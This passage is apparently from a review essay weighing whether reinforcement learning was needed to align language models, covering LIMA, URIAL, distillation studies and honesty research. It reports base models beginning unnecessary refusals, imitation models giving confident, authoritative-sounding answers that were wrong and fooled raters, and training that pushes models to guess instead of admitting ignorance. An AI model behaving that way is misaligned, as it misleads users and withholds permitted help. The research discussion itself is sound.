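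Their explanation is that a base model can already match answers to questions. Given a prompt, Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to a different prompt 80.4% of the time. After ordinary instruction training, the figure was 77.4%, so training had not improved this ability. The base model assigns other kinds of text, such as another question, a higher probability than any answer, so it is enough to raise the probability of answers in general.

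Training on a single narrow task also changed how a model responded to other requests. After Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 only on poems, it answered ordinary questions in prose and won 22.9% of comparisons. Training on mathematics problems gave a win rate of 23.7%. But training on chess games gave only 2.1%, because the model kept writing chess games whatever the user asked.

They went further and replaced training with three rules written by hand. The rules act on the next-token probabilities through a product,

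p(w) ∝ p_base(w) · p_rules(w)

where w is a possible next token. The first rule makes the end of the answer more likely as it grows longer. The second raises or lowers the probability of 15 fixed tokens, including "I" and "We", with which the base model tended to begin unnecessary refusals. The third discourages repetition. With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one of them cut the figure to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

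This supports the hypothesis better than the token comparison does, because the rules written by Hewitt and colleagues show that some useful changes are simple. They note that a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of its moves, yet knowing which of the other moves to change could be very hard. Llama 2 might already have seen instruction data in pretraining, so they repeated the training experiments on an OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included any, and got similar results.

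But a 24.4% win rate means losing about three quarters of the time, and the opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on LIMA's data, which is far weaker than a commercial assistant. The experiments explain why a base model so readily begins to answer questions, but they don't show that it answers them well.

### Where prompting falls short

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried URIAL on more base models, including the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI gave them access to. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 scored each reply out of 10. The table shows results for five models.

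| Base model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Official assistant, first turn | Official assistant, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL beat the official assistants built on the first two models, which Lin and colleagues had also tested. It fell more than a point behind on the two newer Llama models and exactly a point behind on GPT-4. URIAL did much worse on the second turn, with a gap of four points for GPT-4. It contains no examples of longer conversations, and when Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama 3.1's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the official version.

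They also found that part of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues generated the answers, always choosing the most probable next token and penalizing repetition. With those settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. More examples helped somewhat if they were very good, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

These results show that a prompt is a poor substitute for a company's full post-training, but they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap. The official version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, still beat URIAL by a wide margin. The official assistants also learned from far more data than fits in a prompt.

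Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and supervised fine-tuning using the same sets of three to 4,000 examples. With high-quality data, the two did almost equally well on the first turn of a conversation. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, where the prompted model did worse than the plain base model. They suggest that a prompted model imitates the style of its examples too closely.

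### More examples keep helping with hard tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from judges who compare or grade answers to open-ended questions. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that such judgments measure style more than ability. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, and scored them on benchmarks with checkable answers.

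Performance kept rising with the number of examples, roughly according to a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D the number of examples and b a constant that differs between models and tasks. If b were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. Such a law must fail eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but within the range they tested there was no sign of the plateau that Zhou and colleagues had found.

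They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the instructions from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24% of the time.

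This result weakens LIMA's case, because its main evidence is comparisons of this kind. The comparisons still have some value, since many requests have no single correct answer and style is part of what users want. GPT-4o also preferred the more accurate model on the multi-step questions. But a win rate can be badly misleading when correctness is the priority.

Raghavendra and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers may explain why the two groups disagree. They used GPT-4o to sort the errors and found that formatting errors largely stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. A small dataset may therefore be enough for style, as the hypothesis predicts, but not for mathematics.

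The three did this work at Scale, which sells training data and so benefits if more examples help. But the benchmarks have checkable answers, so this interest had little room to affect the scores. The results count against training on 1,000 examples, but not against supervised training. They also don't directly support reinforcement learning, because all the models learned from demonstrations.

### Measuring alignment in bits

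Part of this dispute is about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with the length of a computer program. A task T consists of a range of inputs, such as grade-school mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring outputs. If θ stands for the weights of a pretrained model and δ for a target score, the complexity of the task given the model is

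C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

This quantity is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it can use the model. A program that solved word problems without the model would presumably be enormous, because it would need to contain a good deal of English and arithmetic. The hypothesis is that many such tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

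No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues construct programs that work and measure those. The true complexity can't be greater than the length of any program that reaches the target, but it may be much smaller. They build programs in three ways:

- The program contains a prompt, often with a few examples, and places it before each question.
- It contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
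- It contains the weights of a small add-on network that someone has already trained.

The length includes the code and everything stored in it, but not the model or standard software libraries. To save space, the program stores text in a form that the model can decompress. A passage to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so more predictable text takes less space. For example, a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one sixteenth takes four.

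On GSM8K, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

This answers Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition. They had taken the hypothesis to imply that a few examples bring a model to its best possible performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't claim this, and they expect that higher targets may require longer programs. With a 151-kilobyte program, nearly 280 times as large, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4%, and still larger programs hardly improved on that. Both groups can therefore be right, since a short program may be enough for a good score but not for the last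 few points.

This answer weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for alignment to count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line. Their results also include less superficial cases. The best GSM8K score they found for the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, the model could reach 82.8%, though that post-training included the GSM8K training problems, which may account for part of the gain.

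All three of their main tasks can be scored automatically. The third, IFEval, tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the models needed slightly more than 1.25 megabytes to reach their best score on it. Nobody has a comparable rule for scoring honesty or for deciding whether a refusal was justified. The score is also an average over a fixed range of inputs, so an assistant could score well and still fail as soon as a malicious user searched for inputs it handles badly.

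*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) finds that later fine-tuning can undo a model's alignment, and that the reversal tends to be stronger when the earlier training data lacked variety. A short program or a small dataset might produce good behaviour that is easy to reverse, and program length doesn't measure how long that behaviour lasts.

### Knowing what to write down

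The experiments give good support to the claim that turning a base model into an assistant takes little information, at least for style and for tasks with checkable answers. They give much less support to the separate claim that people can write this information down as demonstrations without first seeing the model's errors.

The small amount of information needed to turn a language model into an assistant doesn't favour demonstrations over RLHF, because human preferences contain little information too. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. There are 24 ways to order four answers and 362,880 ways to order nine, so a ranking conveys at most 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 bits for nine. Even if every ranking had covered nine answers, together they would contain at most about 76 kilobytes. Reinforcement learning may have been a laborious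 way to supply this small amount of information.

A short message can also be hard to find. A ten-digit telephone number contains only about 33 bits, but nobody can work out a stranger's number just by thinking. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the search that produced it. In that search, they used datasets for each task, tried many settings and kept the best results. So the program's length of 545 bytes is not evidence that a person could have written it by hand.

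In the other experiments, too, people looked at model outputs before settling on what to write. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted their three rules on a separate set of prompts and penalized "I" and "We" because they had seen the base model use those words to refuse. Lin and colleagues had studied how aligned models differ from base models, and what people liked about ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that acknowledging the question improved the answers.

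OpenAI's first labelers came closest to writing demonstrations without examples to learn from, since they began before any assistant of this kind was in use. The SFT model did much worse than the PPO model, perhaps partly because these labelers didn't yet know what made an answer good. One way to learn this is to compare a model's answers, since the person judging sees what the model does.

But people can respond to errors without reinforcement learning. When LIMA lost track of its conversations, Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained the model again with the same supervised loss. The same method might have fixed its failures on implicitly malicious requests, although someone would have had to discover each kind of failure first. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the mental effort of constructing such examples, which is hard to scale up.

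## Copying a model that is already aligned

LIMA used a thousand demonstrations gathered by hand. A developer with access to a finished assistant can instead have it write tens of thousands of demonstrations for a few hundred dollars. This method, called distillation, can turn a base model into a presentable assistant without using reinforcement learning on that model. But most of the assistants used as teachers came from developers who did use reinforcement learning, so distillation may only copy its results.

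### Answers, judgements and token probabilities

In the simplest form of distillation, the student imitates the teacher's answers with the ordinary SFT loss. A teacher can also pick the better of two answers, and the developer then uses its choices for DPO or to train a reward model. The LLM-jp project used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in both ways.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher grades every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American AI company published in October 2025, gives the loss for each token as

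KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = E[log π(x_{t+1} | x_{1..t}) − log π_teacher(x_{t+1} | x_{1..t})]

Here x_{1..t} is the text so far, x_{t+1} is the next token, sampled from the student π, and π_teacher is the teacher. The loss is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the student generates a token that it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives that token 0.05, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the teacher also gives it 0.5, there is no penalty, and if the teacher gives it more, the student gets a small reward.

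Distillation gives the student much denser feedback than one reward per answer. When a 500-token solution is wrong, reinforcement learning gives the student a single number that doesn't identify the faulty step, while a teacher gives it one number for each of the 500 tokens. Thinking Machines Lab writes that reinforcement learning teaches O(1) bits per answer, however long the answer is, and distillation teaches O(N), where N is the number of tokens.

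The company illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student model treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier reasoning.

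Imitating a teacher's answers also gives feedback on every token, but only in text that the teacher would write. A student that makes an early mistake the teacher never makes must continue from a position that was not in its training data. On-policy distillation trains the student on such positions, but it requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often keep hidden.

Whether on-policy distillation avoids reinforcement learning depends partly on how one defines reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab built it on an ordinary reinforcement learning program, which samples answers from the student and updates the student with a reinforcement learning loss. If such a program already has a KL penalty, one can convert it to on-policy distillation by changing a single line to replace the reference model with the teacher. The method keeps the fresh samples and much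 of the optimizer from the 2022 recipe, but doesn't need the other two parts, preference data and a reward model.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Imitation became popular in March 2023, when *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a copy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The Stanford team showed text-davinci-003 samples from a set of 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had it produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on these examples took three hours and cost less than $100.

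Five of the students on the team then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%, but even 43% would be remarkable at that cost. Taori and colleagues also found that Alpaca invented facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

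Two weeks later, the academic group LMSYS released *Vicuna* (2023), a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT. The training used about 70,000 conversations that users had shared on a public website and cost about $300. GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The announcement's title gave this as "90%* ChatGPT Quality", and the asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

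The percentage means less than it seems to. On the same scale, the LLaMA base model, which had no assistant training, earned 74% as many points as Vicuna did. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on only 45% of the questions. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, two of Vicuna's weak points.

### What the raters missed

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such copies more strictly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from public sources. About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The quality surprised the researchers at first.

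However, no copy trained on these broad conversations beat its own base model on any benchmark tested. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. ChatGPT scored 31% on it.

| Base model | No fine-tuning | Broad ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

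Both copies became less accurate after training on broad conversations. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers like those in the test made them more accurate, and brought the larger model nearly two thirds of the way to ChatGPT's score. So a model can learn a specific skill by imitation, but it doesn't gain general knowledge from imitating general conversation. Using a larger base model improved results on every benchmark, while adding more conversations did not.

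The raters and the benchmarks disagreed because the copies had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time and the best-trained copy 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the copy explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but every point was wrong. Crowdworkers without expertise would have needed a long time to notice the errors. Gudibande and colleagues had also removed coding prompts from the human test because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably.

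The copies lacked knowledge that ChatGPT's base model had presumably acquired in pretraining, so their shortcomings are not evidence that they lacked something only reinforcement learning could give. They did learn the manner of an assistant and some of its caution. As they trained on more conversations, they produced less toxic text because they had picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining some requests. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a developer with an equally good base model could easily copy another company's assistant without paying for its own fine-tuning data.

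### When the teacher is as good as the judge

Many open developers added a preference stage after imitation and reported large gains. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues suspected that this stage helped only because it gave the model being trained its first access to GPT-4. The demonstrations in popular datasets came from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, while the preference labels came from GPT-4.

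To test this, they took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from the website that had supplied Vicuna's data and used them to train several base models in four ways. The base models included Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek models.

| Demonstrations | Preference stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's answers to all prompts | none | the baseline |
| GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of prompts | DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 as judge | better than the baseline, often by more than 10 points |
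| GPT-4's answers to all prompts | none | as good as the row above or better, for every base model |
| GPT-4's answers to 10% of prompts | DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 as judge | little or no better than GPT-4's answers alone |

The results are win rates against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. It was fair to start the preference stage from a model trained on only 10 percent of the demonstrations, because training Llama 7B on all of them instead improved it very little. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, which had worked better than using two from the student. The experiment gave similar results when Claude replaced GPT-4 as both teacher and judge.

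GPT-4 judged both the preference pairs and the final test, which should have favoured the preference stage. However, it also wrote the demonstrations for the models that did best without that stage. If GPT-4 gives higher ratings to answers that resemble its own, that would have favoured imitation, and the experiment can't show which bias was larger.

Sharma and colleagues used DPO for most of this work but also tried PPO on Mistral 7B, after supervised training on GPT-3.5's demonstrations. The best of five PPO settings raised the win rate by 3.4 points and the worst lowered it by 0.9, while DPO raised it by 14.4. They report that supervised training on GPT-4's answers did about 20 points better than PPO. They had little computing power for PPO and suspect that this held it back, so the result is better evidence about demonstrations than about how PPO compares with DPO.

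The paper states that a preference stage adds much only if the base model is strong enough and the judge is better than the teacher that wrote the demonstrations. The evidence for the first condition comes from Llama 7B, which gained little from GPT-4's preferences. The paper tested whether Llama's own poor answers were the cause by training Llama on preference pairs made from Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral on pairs made from Llama's.

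| Model in training | Pairs with Llama's answers | Pairs with Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The base model evidently mattered far more than the source of the answers. Mistral scored only 2.6 points lower when trained on Llama's samples instead of its own, a difference about the size of the margin of error. This is a mild exception to the finding that models learn best from their own samples. But one answer in every pair came from GPT-3.5, so neither dataset consisted entirely of a model's own samples.

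A simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests why the second condition matters. It used 100 possible answers ranked by quality, with a teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile and a student's on the 40th. Learning from 500,000 of the teacher's answers gave a higher average reward than learning from preferences over 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, because the pairs contained hardly any very good answers to reinforce. If the student had sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile, learning from preferences could have made it better than the teacher.

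Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their main result to human feedback. People paid to write thousands of answers may lack the time or knowledge to write good ones, but may still prefer a long, detailed answer when they see one. For a language model, comparing two answers can take more computation than writing one, because it has to read both first.

InstructGPT's labelers wrote very short demonstrations, then judged answers from a model that could write much more. OpenAI therefore had weak demonstrations but good judgments, which is when a preference stage should help most. By 2024, developers could buy better demonstrations from an already aligned model for a few cents per answer. The advantage of learning from preferences may therefore have been real in 2022 and smaller two years later, although this experiment did not test that by varying the quality of human demonstrations.

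### A shortcut to the result

To train models to reason, developers now often use on-policy distillation where they might have used reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures that Alibaba's Qwen team published for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Training | AIME 2024, mathematics | GPQA Diamond, science | GPU hours for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
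| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the computation. The company, which sells access to a training service that supports the method, then ran its own version. After imitating 400,000 answers, its student solved 60% of the AIME problems, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% through imitation alone would have taken about 2 million answers and 9 to 30 times as much computation. It made this estimate by extending a trend line, and the 30-fold figure includes the computation the teacher used to write the answers.

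All these savings assume that a good teacher already exists. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab first made the teacher by training the Qwen3 8B base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. The company explains that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to search, which means trying variations until some of them work. A student can skip the search because it only has to learn what the search found.

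It also tested ordinary assistant behaviour. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B only on internal company documents raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but cut its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data mixed in, the model scored 36% on the company questions and 79% on IFEval. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3 8B then raised the IFEval score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned about the company (41%). Alibaba had trained the original assistant behaviour partly with reinforcement learning, but restoring it did not require repeating the reinforcement learning.

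Imitation alone did worse at this, even with ideal data. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on its own answers, the model's IFEval score fell. This is probably because the answers stayed fixed while the model changed, so after the first update it was training on answers from a slightly different model.

On-policy distillation can also fail. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and that a teacher with higher scores doesn't help unless it can do something the student hasn't learned.

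### Many teachers, one student

In 2026, several developers trained separate specialist models and then distilled them into one model, the student. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists. Eight cover reasoning, programming, search and tool use, and the other four cover instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer when appropriate). The student writes an answer to each prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt grades it token by token. The student's only training loss at that stage comes from these grades.

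*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler division, with one expert for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The methods in both reports compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. *Motif 3* (2026) uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose, which requires less computation.

Motif 3 is also the clearest case of reinforcement learning being used to train the teachers rather than the student. The student starts from a supervised model and learns from seven specialists, with all rewards from automatic checks switched off. But the developers had trained six of those specialists with GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value function. Much of the finished model's ability therefore comes from rewards, even though the final stage uses none.

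On-policy training may not be essential for merging specialist models into one student. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), imitating the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain when the specialists have stayed close to the student. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which carefully tuned training on fixed answers matched the on-policy method, while combining the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. All of these alternatives still require training the specialists first.

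### Whether the first teacher needed reinforcement learning

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 with RLHF. Models trained to copy them show that a developer need not repeat reinforcement learning for each new model, but not that OpenAI could have skipped it. In early 2022 there was no comparable assistant to copy, and a copy can't do much better than the model it copies.

This objection is sound, so distillation doesn't count as evidence against reinforcement learning. But a teacher's history of reinforcement learning isn't evidence that it was necessary, because a student copies good answers however the teacher learned to give them. Stanford could have used text-davinci-002, whose final training was supervised, as Alpaca's teacher. OpenAI's later models had also learned from demonstrations and many thousands of human comparisons, and a student that imitates their answers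 benefits from all of this training. If the comparisons accounted for most of the improvement, DPO or rejection sampling might have produced an equally good teacher.

### A model as its own teacher

A more informative case is when the teacher is the same model with written guidance. If a base model behaves well when given a prompt or a set of principles, a developer can train it to behave that way without that guidance, and no outside assistant is involved.

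In 2021, Anthropic used context distillation to train a language model to respond without a prompt as it did when prompted with 14 sample conversations. This is the clearest case of copying an aligned model without reinforcement learning, because none was used at any stage. The resulting assistant was weaker than Anthropic's later RLHF models, but nobody knows how well the same approach could have worked with a better prompt.

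Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, replaces the conversations with written principles. In its supervised stage, a model answers provocative requests, criticizes its answers against a principle and rewrites them. Anthropic then fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, which makes it less harmful without reinforcement learning or human labels for harm. But the model that wrote and revised the answers had already been trained with RLHF to be helpful, so reinforcement learning still contributed indirectly. A second stage uses reinforcement learning again, with preferences from a model. It is unclear whether a base model with a good prompt could have written equally good revisions.

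*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) uses a single principle, such as "best for humanity", to get feedback from Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model. The model first answers a request, then criticizes other answers using its own as a reference, and then chooses the better one. The researchers report that policies trained on these choices did significantly better on benchmarks. Meta had already used reinforcement learning (PPO) on the Llama 2 chat models, and the researchers used reinforcement learning again to train the new policies.

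*Open Character Training* (2025) applies the idea to a model's character, giving models 11 different personas. For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution, trained the model with DPO on pairs of generated answers, and then fine-tuned it on texts in which a model reflects on its own character. They used no reinforcement learning, but they started with released assistant versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3.

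Llama 3.1 is the most relevant of these models to whether reinforcement learning was necessary, because neither Meta's post-training nor the character training had a reinforcement learning stage. However, some of the models that supplied data for this training may themselves have been trained with reinforcement learning. The character training also changed the persona of an existing assistant, which does not show that the same steps could turn a base model into an assistant.

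So the only one of these cases that used no reinforcement learning at any stage is also the oldest and simplest. URIAL's three examples suggest that repeating it with a modern base model and a better prompt would work much better. But URIAL's prompt drew on Llama 2's chat model, and a modern base model may not be independent of earlier assistants either.

### Assistant text in pretraining data

Web text now contains many conversations with assistants. By May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Gudibande and colleagues could collect about 90,000 shared dialogues from one website, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 examples from public chat servers, all without querying OpenAI's service. A base model that trains on such pages learns to predict how an assistant replies. If a little fine-tuning then turns it into a good assistant, that may be partly because of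 the training given to the assistant whose replies it learned from.

It is hard to say how large a part this plays. The conversations that Gudibande and colleagues used for training came to at most 150 million tokens. They would make up at most 0.015% of a trillion-token corpus, the size used to train the smaller LLaMA models. Even that small share would contain up to 200 times as much text as LIMA's entire training set. Examples scattered through pretraining presumably teach less than the same examples concentrated in a final stage, so the comparison shows only that a tiny share could matter. The share has surely grown since 2023.

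This is probably not the whole explanation, because Hewitt and colleagues got similar results from an OLMo model without deliberate instruction data. But that model could still have been trained on transcripts from ordinary web pages.

The safest evidence about what would have worked in 2022 therefore comes from older base models, such as GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models. Results from the base models of 2025 and 2026 show how little post-training a developer needs now that assistants exist.

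## What reinforcement learning adds and what it costs

Two assistants can have the same win rate and still differ in whether they admit ignorance, cope with unusual requests or flatter their users. In 2023 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the work on PPO, and Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, both argued that honesty in particular requires reinforcement learning.

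### Learning to say "I don't know"

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an example from a talk by Schulman. In a demonstration written for training, the question is the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". Imitating this answer teaches the model to use what it knows if it learned about the film in pretraining, but to name a film without knowing the answer if it didn't. The labeler who wrote the answer can't tell which of these the model is learning.

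Goldberg (2023) adds that the harm comes from generalization. A model that only memorized "Solo" would be no worse on other questions, but developers want it to learn a general habit, and here that habit is answering when it doesn't know the answer. Leo Gao made a similar argument in December 2021 in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*.

A reward, by contrast, can depend on whether the model's own answer was right. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

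p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The average score from answering is positive only when p is above 75%. A model with a 40% chance of naming the film loses 1.4 points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. With a 90% chance, it gains 0.6 points. Supervised training on the demonstration instead pushes the uncertain model to answer. If the model gives "Solo" a probability of 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and it falls only as the model gives that answer a higher probability.

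If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses k points, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). With no penalty, this threshold is zero, and guessing always improves the expected score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that post-training often creates this incentive by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error. He proposes a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers, like the one above, though his argument is theoretical.

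Reinforcement learning can't reward abstention if the model never abstains. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some supervised examples of "I don't know". Schulman divides the work the same way, with imitation teaching the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning teaching it when.

Schulman also saw that OpenAI's reward model was poorly suited to teaching a model when to abstain, because it learned which of two answers was better but not by how much. Labelers who prefer a right answer to an abstention, and an abstention to a wrong answer, will produce the same rankings whether the penalty for an error should be 3 points or 0.1. But a model should be at least 75% confident before answering under the first penalty, and only 9% under the second. Labelers also can't always check the facts, so they may reward whatever sounds right.

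The scoring rule requires a way to check whether an answer is correct, so it is closer to verifiable rewards than to human preferences. The argument also doesn't support PPO over other methods, since Goldberg counts any method that uses an external score as reinforcement learning.

### Finding out what the model knows

Goldberg's case against supervised training depends on developers not knowing which facts the model has learned. They can partly find out by testing it. For Llama 3, which had no reinforcement learning stage, Meta took passages from the pretraining data and had the model write questions about them. It then sampled several answers to each question and checked them against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta generated a refusal and used it as a demonstration.

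If a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, ten samples will include at least one right answer more than 99% of the time. Rejection sampling that keeps only the best answer would therefore train the model to imitate a lucky guess. Meta avoided this by judging all the answers to a question together.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested Schulman's mechanism directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a Google model on questions and answers, varying the share of facts that were new to the model. It learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors on other questions. Stopping training early prevented much of this increase in errors. Schulman was therefore right about the danger, but developers can reduce it without reinforcement learning.

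DPO offers another way to learn from wrong answers. The abstract of an MIT CSAIL talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists better factuality among DPO's uses. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues ranked a model's answers by automatic estimates of their accuracy, then trained the model on the ranked pairs with DPO. Their 7-billion-parameter model had a 58% lower rate of factual errors in biographies than Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had trained with PPO. This shows that a model can learn from its errors without PPO, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm works better, because Meta was training a general assistant, not a specialist in accuracy.

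There is little evidence that ordinary preference training makes models more honest. InstructGPT invented facts more often than its supervised counterpart. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, warns that RLHF can also worsen a model's calibration, meaning the match between its confidence and its accuracy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that on multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the pretrained GPT-4 and 7.4 points after post-training. Since post-training also included supervised fine-tuning, PPO may not be responsible for the whole increase.

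### Requests unlike the training data

An assistant's usefulness also depends on how it handles requests that nobody anticipated. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They trained some models to summarize Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. They trained others to follow general instructions and also tested them on two sets of prompts that differed from the training data. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer.

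PPO beat SFT on every test, with both familiar and new kinds of prompts. But a model can do better on new prompts simply because it is better overall, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each model's score fell on them. The drop from Reddit to news was similar for all three methods. It was also similar on AlpacaEval, the easier of the two new instruction sets, although PPO's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5%. PPO generalized clearly better only on the harder set, where each prompt contained several steps that often built on each other.

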